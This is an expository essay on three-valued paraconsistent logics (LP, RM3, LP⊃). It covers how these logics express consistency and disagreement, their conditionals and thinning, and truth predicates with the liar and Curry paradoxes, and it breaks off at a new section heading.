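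Middelburg shows what we would have to add to LP for it to express consistency. One candidate is a new conditional that has the value of its consequent when its antecedent is designated, and the value t otherwise. It supports detachment and is not monotone, but it still gives b when both its parts are b, so the language still cannot say that A is consistent. If we also add a constant F that always has the value f, we can write "(if A then F) or (if not-A then F)", which is f when A is b and t when A is t or f. Adding only the constant would not be enough, because every formula would still be monotone. To express consistency, a language must give up both monotonicity and the rule that a formula has the value b whenever all its parts do.

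Scharp's *Shrieking in the Face of Vengeance* explains why adding a predicate J for "just true" is dangerous for a dialetheist. J should give t when a sentence is true and not false, and f otherwise. Now let c be a name for the sentence "c is not just true". If the sentence is t, then "c is just true" is t, and the sentence, which denies this, is f. If the sentence is b or f, then "c is just true" is f, and the sentence is t. So the sentence cannot have any of the three values, and no assignment is possible for a language that contains it. Since an inference is invalid only if some assignment provides a counterexample, every inference in that language is valid. Philosophers call this a revenge paradox, because the vocabulary introduced to describe the solution to the liar produces a new liar.

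The argument works only if c names the sentence "c is not just true" itself. If c named a sentence that was only materially equivalent to "c is not just true", that sentence could have the value b while "c is not just true" had the value t, and the equivalence would still be designated.

Dialetheists themselves need the notion that LP cannot express. As Scharp observes, they say that the liar is both true and not true but that "Earth is a planet" is just true, and they want the second claim to exclude something. This makes it less convincing for them to reply that LP has lost nothing because a notion that leads to triviality was never coherent.

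Scharp also argues that the problem extends well beyond the words "just true". In one of his examples, Brad says that a park bench is dilapidated, Sarah asks whether it might also be not dilapidated, and Brad says no. Brad had assumed from the start that his description excluded its negation, as people nearly always do. On a dialetheist's account, the words alone do not exclude it, and adding "and this matter is consistent" doesn't help, since a matter may be both consistent and not consistent. An agent that wants to check that a plan succeeds and does not also fail has the same difficulty. Beall's remedy is to add rules under which particular contradictions do lead to triviality, so the rules impose the restriction, rather than any sentence.

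### Why "not" does not express disagreement

Suppose one doctor says that a patient is allergic to penicillin and another says that she is not. We would normally take the second doctor to be saying that the first is wrong. In LP, however, both sentences hold when "she is allergic" has the value b, so the second doctor's assertion does not rule out the first doctor's.

Bex-Priestley and Shemmer (2024), in *Disagreement for Dialetheists*, describe the problem in terms of exclusive attitudes, which cannot both be correct. In their example, Aaron believes the liar sentence and Betty believes its negation. According to a dialetheist, both are right, and each should also adopt the other's belief. Believing A and believing not-A are therefore not always exclusive. If two doctors disagree about penicillin, a dialetheist will presumably think that only one of them can be right, but the word "not"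 doesn't convey this, because it has the same meaning in their disagreement as in the liar sentence.

LP's valid inferences do not uniquely determine the meaning of "not". Restall (2026), in *The Logic of Paradox as a substructural logic*, notes that a language can have two negations that each meet all of LP's requirements but are not equivalent. This cannot happen in classical logic. If not₁ and not₂ are both classical negations and not₁-A holds, then excluded middle gives "A or not₂-A", and the disjunctive syllogism gives not₂-A. The converse works in the same way, so the two are equivalent. This proof fails in LP because the disjunctive syllogism is invalid there.

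### Rejection as an attitude

Priest answers that we disagree with a claim by rejecting it. In a passage that Bex-Priestley and Shemmer quote, he writes that "to reject something is to refuse to believe it". Rejection is a state of mind, and denial is the speech act that expresses it, much as assertion expresses belief. On this view, belief is the correct attitude to every truth, including gluts, and rejection is the correct attitude to everything else. So it is incorrect to reject the liar, because it is true as well as false.

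This departs from Gottlob Frege's view that to deny a sentence is just to assert its negation. *A Paradox of Rejection* (Brouwer 2014) compares assertion with answering "yes" to a question and denial with answering "no". Someone with no opinion gives neither answer.

Denial avoids the limits on LP's formulas because it is not a connective and has no truth table. A doctor who accepts "the patient has a fever" and rejects "the patient does not have a fever" conveys that the fever is an ordinary fact and not a glut, which no formula of LP can express. But she cannot put the denial inside a larger sentence, so she cannot use it to write the rule "if the fever is just a fact, order the test" or to say that everything in the patient's file is just true. A theory also contains only sentences that a reasoner accepts. To record rejections, the reasoner needs a second list and rules connecting it to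 the theory.

Logicians have proposed rules for accepting and rejecting claims. One, which Brouwer reports, is that nobody should accept all the premises of a valid argument while rejecting its conclusion. Carrara and Strollo (2021) present a calculus of refutation in which A and not-A may both be true, but no one can correctly both assert and deny A.

### Paradoxes of rejection

Bex-Priestley and Shemmer argue that belief and rejection are not exclusive either. They build on Julien Murzi and Massimiliano Carrara's paradox about a sentence D, which reads "It is correct to reject D". Suppose D is true, whether or not it is also false. Then it is correct to believe D, because belief is the correct attitude to truths, and it is also correct to reject D, because that is what D says. Suppose instead that D is not true. Then it is correct to reject D, which is what D says, so D is true after all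 and it is correct to believe it.

A dialetheist could avoid this by forbidding sentences about when rejection is correct. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer find that implausible for a natural language. It would also be awkward for dialetheists, who often point out that rival solutions to the liar restrict what we can say.

Replacing rejection with some other attitude doesn't seem to help. Suppose disagreement is any attitude that is never correct together with belief, and let O be the sentence "It is correct to disagree with O". If O is true, believing it and disagreeing with it are both correct, which the definition rules out. So we would have to say that O is not true and that it is not correct to disagree with it either. But if someone believed O, we would have to tell them that they are mistaken, which looks very much like correctly disagreeing with O.

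Denial is still useful in ordinary cases. Nothing in the argument suggests that two doctors could both be correct if one believes an ordinary diagnosis and the other rejects it. But a defender of negation could make a similar point, since asserting not-A excludes A whenever A is not a glut. Dialetheists gave up negation as the mark of disagreement because it was not exclusive in *every* case, and by that standard they should give up denial too. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer conclude that dialetheists should drop this standard. On Bex-Priestley and Shemmer's own account, two people with a common project, such as finding out the truth, disagree if the difference between their attitudes shows that at least one of them has a reason to change. The doctors therefore disagree, but Aaron and Betty do not. The account gives no definite answer when one person believes D and another rejects it, which Bex-Priestley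 and Shemmer count in its favour because our intuitions about the case are also unclear.

Brouwer's paradox concerns the proposition R, "I reject R", and a transparent agent, meaning one who has complete and accurate opinions about her own attitudes. It does not mention truth or correctness. If the agent accepts R, she accepts that she rejects it, and since she is accurate about herself, she does reject it. If she rejects R, she accepts that she rejects it, which is to accept R. If she does neither, she rejects the proposition that she rejects R, which is R itself, so she rejects R after all. In every case she both accepts and rejects R, which Brouwer takes to be irrational by definition.

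People who have never thought about R escape the paradox, but a transparent agent cannot, because she has a view about whether she rejects it. Brouwer concludes that even an ideal agent must fall short somewhere, and argues that nothing disastrous follows. Priest had earlier discussed a related proposition, "It is irrational to believe this", and accepted a contradiction about what is rational. The corresponding response to R would be that one may rationally accept and reject the same thing. Dialetheists introduced rejection to exclude acceptance, and it would then no longer do so.

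## What does the RM3 conditional add, and what does it still leave out?

RM3 has the same three values as LP, the same tables for "not", "and" and "or", and the same designated values, t and b. It adds a conditional, written A → B, that supports detachment. LP cannot define a useful conditional of this kind, so RM3 has to introduce it as a new connective.

We can derive the table for the RM3 conditional, →, by changing two entries in the table for the material conditional. Detachment fails for A ⊃ B because the conditional is b when A is b and B is f. Changing that entry to f gives a conditional that detaches, written here as A ⇒ B. It has the value of B when A is designated, and the value t otherwise. But ⇒ does not contrapose. When A is t and B is b, A ⇒ B is b, while not-B ⇒ not-A is f, because not-B is b and not-A is f. To make the two agree without losing detachment, we have to change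 A ⇒ B to f in this row as well, and the result is →.

| A | B | A ⊃ B | A ⇒ B | A → B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | t | t | t | t |
| t | b | b | b | f |
| t | f | f | f | f |
| b | t | t | t | t |
| b | b | b | b | b |
| b | f | b | f | f |
| f | t | t | t | t |
| f | b | t | t | t |
| f | f | t | t | t |

In the last column, A → B is f when B is less true than A in the order f, b, t. It is b when A and B are both b, and t in all other cases. So A → B holds if and only if B is at least as true as A.

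RM3 has the same definition of validity as LP. Basu and Chakraborty (2021), in *Restricted Rules of Inference and Paraconsistency*, list fifteen axioms and two rules, adjunction and detachment, which together yield the valid inferences and no others. (Middelburg states a stricter condition, on which a conclusion may be b only if every premise is b. That cannot be right for the axioms in the same survey, because adjunction is one of their rules, and A = t with B = b would refute it.)

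### Where the conditional comes from

In *Axiomatization of a partial system of three-value calculus of propositions*, Sobociński (1952) gave axioms for the three-valued logic of "if" and "not" that is now named after him. Relevance logicians reached the same truth table in a different way. Alan Ross Anderson and Nuel Belnap wanted a conditional whose antecedent is relevant to its consequent. They objected in particular to the classical theorems A → (B → A) and A → (not-A → B), because B can be any sentence. Middelburg treats the absence of these theorems as the distinguishing feature of relevance logics, and points out that it makes them all paraconsistent.

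R-mingle, or RM, is Anderson and Belnap's main system, R, with the added axiom A → (A → A). Tamura (1971), in *The Implicational Fragment of R-mingle*, traces the name to a rule that Ohnishi and Matsumoto called "mingle", and credits the logic to Robert Meyer and J. Michael Dunn.

Meyer proved that the theorems of RM are the sentences that take a designated value however integers are assigned to their variables. An integer is designated if it is zero or positive, and negation turns a into −a. *On Purely Relevant Logics* (Avron, 1986) states the rule for the conditional: if a ≤ b, then a → b is the greater of −a and b, and otherwise it is the lesser. If we allow only −1, 0 and 1 and read them as f, b and t, this rule gives the table above, and the resulting logic is RM3.

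Restricting RM to three values adds theorems. "A or (A → B)" is valid in RM3, because if A does not hold then it is f, and nothing is less true than f. It fails in RM, where A may be −1 and B −2. Dunn, in *Algebraic completeness results for R-mingle and its extensions*, showed that finite truth tables suffice for every proper extension of RM, including RM3. The restriction makes no difference for sentences built from → and "not" alone. Avron notes that this part of RM is Sobociński's logic, a link that Parks (1972) had covered in a short note.

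### What the conditional restores

The classical rules of modus ponens, modus tollens, transitivity and reductio fail for the conditional in LP. All four are valid for RM3's →, as we can check from the order of the values.

- **Modus ponens.** If A is designated and B is at least as true as A, then B is designated.
- **Transitivity.** If B is at least as true as A, and C at least as true as B, then C is at least as true as A.
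- **Contraposition.** Negation reverses the order, so A → B and not-B → not-A always have the same value. With modus ponens this gives modus tollens.
- **Reductio.** "B and not-B" is never higher than b. If A implies it, then A is at most b, so not-A holds.

Contraction is valid too, since A → (A → B) always has the same value as A → B. Relevance logicians did not object to this rule, but Curry's paradox uses it.

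Explosion and the disjunctive syllogism contain no conditional, so they are as invalid in RM3 as in LP. The RM3 conditional does change the status of the sentence corresponding to explosion. "(A and not-A) ⊃ B" is a tautology, but "(A and not-A) → B" is not, because it has the value f when A is b and B is f.

Suppose the hospital computer records its two rules with the new conditional. Its beliefs are then O (she was born before 1960), not-O, O → V (if so, she is due the vaccine), H (she has a fever) and H → C (if so, she needs a blood test). C now follows by detachment, so the patient gets her blood test. In LP, all the beliefs held under an assignment that made H a glut and C false. With the new conditional, H → C has the value f under that assignment, so the assignment is no longer a counterexample. Nothing follows about penicillin. All five beliefs are designated if O and V are b, H and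 C are t, and "she is allergic" is f.

V also follows, although the only reason to think she is due the vaccine is a claim that the records contradict. If the computer had another rule, not-O → not-V, it would also derive not-V. In RM3, contradictions spread through the conditionals a reasoner accepts, and it is hard to see how a conditional with unrestricted detachment could prevent this.

Contradictions also spread backwards through →, from consequent to antecedent. Suppose a database contains H, about a patient's fever, and H → C, where C is about a blood test. A nurse then enters not-C. Detachment gives C, which contradicts the nurse's entry, and modus tollens gives not-H, which contradicts H even though nobody had disputed the fever. If the rule were H ⇒ C instead, H could be t while C was b, and the contradiction would be confined to C. Contraposition may therefore do more harm than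 good in a database.

### Why thinning has to fail

Hazen and Pelletier call the principle A → (B → A) "thinning". It fails in RM3 when A is b and B is t. B → A is then t → b, which is f, so the whole formula is b → f, which is also f.

No paraconsistent logic can have a conditional that satisfies thinning, detachment and contraposition, because explosion follows from the three together. Here "if" can be any of the three conditionals.

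1. A. (premise)
2. Not-A. (premise)
3. If not-B, then A. (from line 1, by thinning and detachment)
4. If not-A, then B. (from line 3, by contraposition and double negation)
5. B. (from lines 2 and 4, by detachment)

Let A be b and B be f. The values of the five lines then depend on the conditional.

| Line | ⊃ | ⇒ | → |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A | b | b | b |
| 2. Not-A | b | b | b |
| 3. If not-B, then A | b | b | f |
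| 4. If not-A, then B | b | f | f |
| 5. B | f | f | f |

The material conditional keeps thinning and contraposition but gives up detachment, so the proof fails at line 5. With ⇒ it fails at line 4, which uses contraposition, and with → it fails at line 3, which uses thinning. Anyone who wants a conditional that detaches must therefore choose between thinning and contraposition. Adding axioms to RM3 does not avoid this choice. Middelburg reports that adding A → (B → A), or any other classical tautology that RM3 lacks, turns RM3 into classical logic.

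### Conditional proof

In ordinary mathematics we prove "if A then B" by assuming A and deriving B. The deduction theorem justifies this, but it fails for → in RM3. For example, A and B together entail A, but A alone does not entail B → A. Basu and Chakraborty give an example in which the premise and conclusion are both logical truths. "p or not-p" entails "q or not-q", since "q or not-q" holds under every assignment. But "(p or not-p) → (q or not-q)" has the value f when p is t and q is b.

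The cause is that valid inferences only have to preserve designation, so they may lead from t to b, whereas A → B is f when A is t and B is b. A → B is a logical truth if and only if A entails B *and* not-B entails not-A. This is because A → B is f only when A is designated and B is f, which refutes the first entailment, or when A is t and B is b, which refutes the second. An RM3 reasoner that has derived B from A must therefore still derive not-A from not-B before it may assert A → B.

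Adjunction has to be a separate rule for a related reason. If A → (B → (A and B)) were a theorem, thinning would follow by transitivity, because "A and B" implies A. Avron thinks relevance logicians never dealt with this satisfactorily. They gave up the theorem, kept the rule, and then redefined "proof" to keep some version of the deduction theorem. Avron counts three competing definitions and calls them all ad hoc. Avron also objects that, on these definitions, one may infer "A and (B → B)" from A and B → B together but not from A alone, although B → B is a logical truth. RM3 has the same oddity at the level of theorems. "A → (A and (B → B))" is not valid, since it is f when A is t and B is b.

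### The remaining irrelevance

One would at least expect these sacrifices to buy relevance, and they only partly do. In R, A → B is a theorem only if A and B share an atom. In RM3 this sentence is valid:

(A and not-A) → (B or not-B).

RM3 validates (A ∧ ¬A) → (B ∨ ¬B) even when A and B are unrelated, because the antecedent is never higher than b and the consequent is never lower. For example, "it is raining and not raining" implies "the moon is or is not made of cheese". This is harmless in practice, since the reasoner already accepts every instance of excluded middle.

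"(A → B) or (B → A)" is also valid, because given any two truth values, one is at least as high as the other. So either the patient's fever implies that she is allergic to penicillin, or her allergy implies that she has a fever. This is a strange theorem for a relevance logic to have, although the reasoner usually cannot tell which implication holds and so cannot detach a conclusion from either.

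Avron blames the combination of adjunction with a relevant conditional. If we restrict adjunction in RM, we get a weaker logic in which A → B is a theorem only if A and B share an atom. There, "(A → B) or (B → A)" means that A and B are relevant to each other. Adding it as an axiom for all A and B restores RM. So using RM or RM3 in effect means assuming that all sentences are relevant to one another. Dunn, in *R-Mingle is Nice, and so is Arnon Avron*, calls RM only "semi-relevant", though still paraconsistent.

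The restriction to three linearly ordered values also contributes. Hazen and Pelletier point out that "A and not-A" entails "B or not-B" in LP and in K3, but not in Belnap's four-valued logic, where A may be "both" while B is "neither". They find it "rather silly" for a logic to allow gluts and gaps but never the two together, because one glut should not rule out gaps everywhere else.

### Two conditionals in one language

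The logic that adds ⇒ to LP has several names, including PAC and A3. Middelburg's is LP⊃, although the symbol there stands for ⇒ and not for the material conditional. (Hazen and Pelletier write the two arrows the other way round, with → for the conditional that satisfies the deduction theorem.)

LP⊃ is easier to reason in. Premises together with A entail B if and only if the premises alone entail A ⇒ B, so conditional proof works as usual. Hazen and Pelletier show that every classically valid inference that doesn't use negation is also valid in LP⊃. Feferman complained that LP does not allow sustained ordinary reasoning, and they reply that "something like" it is possible in LP⊃.

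RM3 and LP⊃ can nevertheless express the same things, because each conditional is definable from the other:

A → B has the same value as (A ⇒ B) and (not-B ⇒ not-A).

A ⇒ B has the same value as B or (A → B).

The two conditionals differ only when A is t and B is b. In that row, A ⇒ B is b and not-B ⇒ not-A is f, so their conjunction is f, the same value as A → B. B is b and A → B is f, so their disjunction is b, the same value as A ⇒ B. The conjunction and disjunction also have the required values in the other eight rows. Hazen and Pelletier call the two logics synonymous because translating a sentence into the other logic and back gives an equivalent sentence.

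The deduction theorem fails for RM3's conditional, →, but this doesn't limit the language. An RM3 reasoner that has derived B from A can always record the result as "B or (A → B)". It can infer B from this formula and A, but it can't contrapose the formula.

The two conditionals also give different versions of "if and only if". With →, the biconditional holds only when A and B have the same value, so we may replace one by the other inside any sentence. With ⇒, it also holds when A is t and B is b, even though their negations are not equivalent, since not-A is then f and not-B is b. If we write the biconditional in the T-schema with →, T⟨A⟩ must have the same value as A. With ⇒, T⟨A⟩ could be t while A is b.

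### "Just true" and the constant F

RM3 is not monotone, but b → b is b, so a formula still has the value b whenever all its atoms do. Like LP, RM3 therefore cannot express "A is just true" or "A is consistent". According to Middelburg, RM3 and LP⊃ can define exactly the truth tables that give b when every input is b and give t or f when every input is t or f. So any rules the hospital computer writes with → are still compatible with every sentence in its records being a glut.

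As with ⇒, the remedy is to add the constant F, which always has the value f. An ordinary falsehood such as "0 = 1" cannot replace F, because some assignment may make it a glut. Hazen and Pelletier observe that in a language with quantifiers over propositions, "every proposition holds" can serve as F. With F, we can define three useful formulas.

| | A = t | A = b | A = f |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → F ("A is only false") | f | f | t |
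| not-A → F ("A is just true") | t | f | f |
| (A → F) or (not-A → F) ("A is consistent") | t | f | t |

In RM3, a doctor can rule out A by asserting A → F, whereas in LP she could do so only by rejecting A. Unlike a rejection, A → F can occur inside other sentences, so "If the fever is just a fact, order the test" can be written as (not-H → F) → C.

The disjunctive syllogism also becomes available for sentences that the reasoner has declared just true. Suppose the computer holds the old material rule H ⊃ C, which means "not-H or C", together with not-H → F. Then C follows by cases. If not-H holds, then F holds, and F entails everything, including C. If not-H does not hold, then C must hold for the material rule to be true.

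The declaration may be wrong. If a nurse later enters not-H, the computer derives F, and from F it derives every sentence in its language, including that the patient is allergic to penicillin. In this setting, excluding a contradiction means accepting that everything would follow from it.

### Logics of formal inconsistency

The Brazilian logician Newton da Costa built logics in which a reasoner can say that a particular sentence A is "well-behaved". In the first of these systems, the reasoner does so by asserting not-(A and not-A), which is not a theorem there, and reductio then works for A. The same assertion would be useless in LP or RM3, because not-(A and not-A) holds for every A.

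Walter Carnielli and others generalised the approach to a large family, the logics of formal inconsistency. Many of them have a primitive operator for "A is consistent". In these logics, A and not-A do not entail everything, but A, not-A and "A is consistent" together do. Middelburg notes that LP⊃ falls outside the family because it cannot express consistency. LP⊃ with F belongs to the family, since the operator can be defined in it. The same is true of RM3 with F, given that the two conditionals are interdefinable.

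In *On the Strongest Three-Valued Paraconsistent Logic Contained in Classical Logic*, Middelburg (2017) counts the three-valued logics that contain no classically invalid inference and whose "and", "or" and "if" obey the usual rules, including the deduction theorem. There are 8 suitable tables for "and", 32 for "or", 2 for "not" and 16 for "if", which makes 8,192 logics, all of which can express consistency. In most of them, "A and B" and "B and A" can differ in value, or some equally basic law fails. Only 32 satisfy the simplest laws for "and" and "or", and only one, LP⊃ with F, satisfies a full list of eleven laws. RM3's conditional is not among the 16 tables for "if" because it does not satisfy the deduction theorem.

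The counts apply to languages without a truth predicate. Once a language has F, → and a truth predicate that gives T⟨A⟩ the value of A, it can define "just true" for its own sentences, and the revenge paradox that Scharp describes returns. Leaving F out of RM3 does not prevent paradox, because → can produce Curry's paradox without it.

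## Can a reasoner using LP or RM3 describe its own truth?

An LP reasoner can have a truth predicate that works for every sentence of its language, including sentences about truth, without proving everything. An RM3 reasoner cannot, because its stronger conditional produces Curry's paradox. It can still have such a predicate for sentences that do not contain the conditional.

### What a truth predicate has to do

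Beall and Ripley (2011), in *Nonclassical theories of truth*, distinguish three requirements on a truth predicate T. One is the T-schema, T⟨A⟩ if and only if A. Another is that capture (from A to T⟨A⟩) and release (from T⟨A⟩ to A) are valid rules. The strongest is transparency, which lets us replace either of A and T⟨A⟩ with the other anywhere inside a longer sentence.

LP easily satisfies the T-schema stated with the material biconditional ≡, because A ≡ B is b whenever either side is b. Priest (2017), in *What If?*, uses this to show that the schema does not make LP trivial, even with all the truths of arithmetic added. If we take the ordinary natural numbers and let T⟨A⟩ be b for every sentence A, every instance of the schema is designated, but 0 = 1 is still f.

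The schema does still produce the liar's contradiction. If L is the sentence not-T⟨L⟩, its instance of the schema is T⟨L⟩ ≡ not-T⟨L⟩. Written out with "not", "and" and "or", this becomes

(not-T⟨L⟩ or not-T⟨L⟩) and (not-not-T⟨L⟩ or T⟨L⟩),

which reduces to "not-T⟨L⟩ and T⟨L⟩". So anyone who accepts the instance has already accepted the contradiction, without using excluded middle or detachment.

This model is hopeless as an account of truth because it makes "'0 = 1' is true" a glut. The material schema also has a more serious weakness. Because ≡ does not detach, the schema alone supports neither capture nor release. In one of Priest's examples, someone accepts that everything the Bible says is true and knows it says that there is a time for every purpose under heaven. She can conclude that this statement is true, but not that there is a time for every purpose. Similarly, a truth predicate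 is the natural way to endorse the infinitely many axioms of arithmetic at once, but a reasoner that accepts "all the axioms of arithmetic are true" could not infer any of them from it.

Both rules become valid if T⟨A⟩ always has the same value as A.

### The fixed-point construction

In 1975 Saul Kripke showed how to build a truth predicate of this kind for a language with truth-value gaps. Priest describes a version for gluts, which starts with a predicate T that is as inconsistent as possible and removes contradictions stage by stage.

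We add T to the language of arithmetic, which has "not", "and", "or", "everything" and "something". Arithmetical sentences keep their ordinary values, t or f, throughout. We can let T be false of any number that is not the code of a sentence. The other values of T change as follows.

1. At stage 0, T⟨A⟩ is b for every sentence A.
2. At each following stage, T⟨A⟩ takes the value that A had one stage earlier.
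3. After an infinite run of stages there is a limit stage. T⟨A⟩ is t there if it became t at some earlier stage, f if it became f, and b if it has been b all along. The process then continues as in step 2.

| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 = 0 | t | t | t | t |
| T⟨0 = 0⟩ | b | t | t | t |
| T⟨T⟨0 = 0⟩⟩ | b | b | t | t |
| T⟨0 = 1⟩ | b | f | f | f |
| T⟨L⟩ | b | b | b | b |
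| L, which is not-T⟨L⟩ | b | b | b | b |

Each additional "is true" takes one more stage to settle. The liar never settles, because T⟨L⟩ starts as b and the negation of b is b.

Limit stages are necessary because some sentences are about infinitely many others. One example is the claim that every sentence in the series 0 = 0, T⟨0 = 0⟩, T⟨T⟨0 = 0⟩⟩ and so on is true. At any finite stage, T is b for the later members, so the claim is b. At the first limit stage, T is t for every member, so the claim becomes t.

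### Why monotonicity matters

The construction succeeds only if the values eventually stop changing, and they do because LP's connectives are monotonic. When parts of an LP sentence move down in the information order, from b to t or f, the sentence either keeps its value or moves down too. Priest extends this result to sentences with "everything" and "something".

Between stage 0 and stage 1, each T⟨A⟩ either stays b or moves down to t or f, since b is at the top. These are the only basic sentences whose values change, so by monotonicity every sentence of the language keeps its value or moves down. At stage 2, T⟨A⟩ takes the value A had at stage 1, so T⟨A⟩ again keeps its value or moves down. The same reasoning applies at all later stages. Nothing ranks below t or f, so each T⟨A⟩ changes at most once.

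The language has only as many sentences as there are natural numbers, but set theory lets us continue the stages well beyond that. If every stage changed the value of some T⟨A⟩, we would run out of sentences, so there must be a stage, the fixed point, after which no T⟨A⟩ changes at the next stage. The next stage gives T⟨A⟩ the value A has at the fixed point. Since T⟨A⟩ doesn't change, it already has that value, so A and T⟨A⟩ have the same value at the fixed point for every sentence A.

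A non-monotone connective can prevent the values from settling. Suppose we add a connective N, where NA is f if A is designated and t if A is f, and let D be the sentence N(T⟨D⟩). At stage 0, T⟨D⟩ is b, so D is f. At stage 1, T⟨D⟩ is f, so D is t. At stage 2, T⟨D⟩ is t, so D is f. The values then alternate forever. Stopping at some stage would not help, since no value of T⟨D⟩ gives D the same value.

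### What the LP reasoner can say about truth

At the fixed point, transparency, capture, release and every instance of the material T-schema hold. The arithmetical sentences keep their values, so 0 = 1 still has the value f and the theory is not trivial. The liar is a glut, so the reasoner accepts both T⟨L⟩ and not-T⟨L⟩. Grounded sentences, whose values trace back to facts about numbers, are never gluts.

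This construction makes some sentences gluts unnecessarily. One is the truth-teller H, which is the sentence T⟨H⟩, or "this sentence is true". It starts as b and stays there, though no contradiction can be derived from it. If we start with T⟨H⟩ as t and every other T⟨A⟩ as b, the values still only move down, and they reach a fixed point at which H is true and not false. Starting with T⟨H⟩ as f instead gives a fixed point at which H is false and not true. Priest thinks that a theory of truth should not contain more contradictions than necessary. This counts against the fixed point at which H is a glut, but gives no reason to prefer t or f for H.

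A reasoner may also want to state which of the three values a sentence has. It can define "A is false" as T⟨not-A⟩ and then describe A in three ways: true and not false, true and false, or false and not true. For 0 = 0, only "true and not false" holds. For the liar, all three descriptions have the value b, so the reasoner accepts all three.

Timothy Smiley used a paradox about such descriptions to argue against dialetheism. Suppose that each sentence has exactly one of the values {1}, {1, 0} and {0}, and let S be the sentence "the value of S is {0}". If the value of S is {1} or {1, 0}, then S is true, so by release its value is also {0}. If the value of S is {0}, then S holds, so by capture it is true and its value is also {1} or {1, 0}. Either way, two different values are identical, and it follows that 0 = 1. Priest replies that the three descriptions can overlap in paradoxical cases, so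 they do not assign one value to each sentence. This fits the calculation for the liar, but it also means that an LP reasoner with this truth predicate cannot use these descriptions to state LP's own semantics, in which every sentence has exactly one of the values t, b and f.

### Curry's paradox

The logician Haskell Curry published his paradox in 1942, though some medieval logicians knew similar ones. Priest gives a version about truth in an essay for the review Inference (2021). Let B be any sentence, such as "Julius Caesar was a frog", and let C be the sentence T⟨C⟩ → B, or "if this sentence is true, then Julius Caesar was a frog". For the moment, → may be any conditional.

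1. T⟨C⟩ ↔ (T⟨C⟩ → B). (the T-schema for C)
2. T⟨C⟩ → (T⟨C⟩ → B). (from line 1, left to right)
3. T⟨C⟩ → B. (from line 2, by **contraction**)
4. (T⟨C⟩ → B) → T⟨C⟩. (from line 1, right to left)
5. T⟨C⟩. (from lines 3 and 4, by **detachment**)
6. B. (from lines 3 and 5, by **detachment**)

The proof does not use negation or explosion. A dialetheist can accept the conclusion of the liar argument, which is only a contradiction, but accepting the conclusion of this argument for every B means accepting every sentence. Nor is it any better when B happens to be true. "Julius Caesar was Roman" is a historical fact, but this is not how one ought to be able to prove it. (With provability in place of truth, nearly the same steps prove Löb's theorem.)

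According to Beall and Ripley, philosophers who respond to the liar by changing the rules for negation have often regarded Curry's paradox as their hardest problem. These philosophers usually want a conditional that detaches and makes the T-schema valid, so Curry's proof has to fail for some other reason.

### Curry's sentence in LP

In LP the conditional is ⊃, so C is the sentence "not-T⟨C⟩ or B". Beall and Ripley describe it as a disjunctive version of the liar, along the lines of "either I'm not true or absurdity is true". Suppose that B has the value f. At stage 0 of the construction T⟨C⟩ is b, so C is b ⊃ f, which is also b, and neither of them changes at any later stage. The lines of the proof then have these values:

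| Line | Value |
|---|---|
| 1. T⟨C⟩ ≡ (T⟨C⟩ ⊃ B) | b |
| 2. T⟨C⟩ ⊃ (T⟨C⟩ ⊃ B) | b |
| 3. T⟨C⟩ ⊃ B | b |
| 4. (T⟨C⟩ ⊃ B) ⊃ T⟨C⟩ | b |
| 5. T⟨C⟩ | b |
| 6. B | f |

The contraction at line 3 is valid in LP, but detachment, used at lines 5 and 6, is not. Line 5 happens to be designated anyway. Only the step to line 6 goes from designated sentences to an undesignated one, because C is a glut and "Caesar was a frog" is only false.

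If B is t instead, C is t too, so whether C is a glut can depend on an ordinary fact. For example, if B is "the patient is allergic to penicillin", C is a glut exactly when she is not allergic.

Priest reports that the philosopher Goodship, who defended the material T-schema in 1996, saw this treatment of Curry's paradox as a major advantage. The liar and Curry's paradox look like the same kind of problem, but most people who keep the full T-schema respond to Curry by rejecting contraction, which has nothing to do with accepting true contradictions. In LP, both sentences are instead gluts, and neither causes further trouble. Priest does not assume that the two paradoxes are alike, but points out that this solution is simpler even if they are not. It works only because ⊃ does not detach.

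### Curry's sentence in RM3

Contraction and detachment are both valid for the RM3 conditional, so Curry's proof is valid in RM3. We can check this with the truth tables by setting B to f and trying each value for T⟨C⟩.

| T⟨C⟩ | C, which is T⟨C⟩ → B | T⟨C⟩ ↔ C |
|---|---|---|
| t | f | f |
| b | f | f |
| f | t | f |

If B is undesignated, no value for its Curry sentence C makes the T-schema for C designated. Any assignment that satisfies this instance of the schema must therefore make B designated. Since every B has a Curry sentence, an assignment that satisfies the whole schema makes every sentence designated. Such an assignment could, for example, give every sentence, including 0 = 1, the value b. A theory in RM3 that contains the full T-schema with ↔ is therefore trivial.

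The T-schema with ⇒ is also trivial, because ⇒ differs from → only when the antecedent is t and the consequent is b, and that case does not occur in this calculation.

Replacing the schema with the rules of capture and release does not help. "A or (A → B)" is valid in RM3, so we can substitute T⟨C⟩ for A and argue by cases.

1. T⟨C⟩ or (T⟨C⟩ → B). (valid in RM3)
2. Suppose T⟨C⟩. By release, C, which is T⟨C⟩ → B. By detachment, B.
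3. Suppose T⟨C⟩ → B. This is C, so by capture, T⟨C⟩. By detachment, B.
4. B. (from lines 1 to 3, since both cases lead to it)

Changing the conditional's truth table does not avoid the problem, as long as the conditional detaches and "if A then A" is valid. Suppose B is f. If T⟨C⟩ is designated, detachment requires C to be f. If T⟨C⟩ is f, then C has the value of "if f then f", which must be designated because "if A then A" is valid. So one of T⟨C⟩ and C is always designated while the other is f. Detachment then requires the conditional from the designated one to the other to be f, so the T-schema fails. A conditional that keeps these two properties and escapes Curry's paradox, such as one that does not contract, therefore needs more than a table for these three values.

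### The claim that RM3 can have the full schema

A claim made in a 2015 online discussion about agents that reason in LP contradicts this result. The participant whose proposal was under discussion wrote that, as far as they could tell, the T-schema could be validated for RM3's conditional. They added that validating it for ⇒, the conditional of LP⊃, should therefore not be too hard, since the two are expressively equivalent.

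The three-valued check above shows that both claims are false. According to the same comment, no conditional for which contraction is valid can have a T-schema, because Curry's paradox would lead to triviality. Contraction is valid for RM3's conditional, so this is also a reason to doubt both claims. The appeal to equivalence is correct, but it counts against the claim, because a language that can define both conditionals contains the Curry sentences for both.

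The comment cites a handbook chapter by Priest for the proofs. In *What If?*, Priest cites that chapter for two results: the material T-schema is non-trivial in LP, and a fixed point with a transparent truth predicate exists. Both concern the language of LP, which has no conditional that satisfies modus ponens. They support a restricted T-schema for RM3, but not one that covers every sentence.

### A schema for sentences without →

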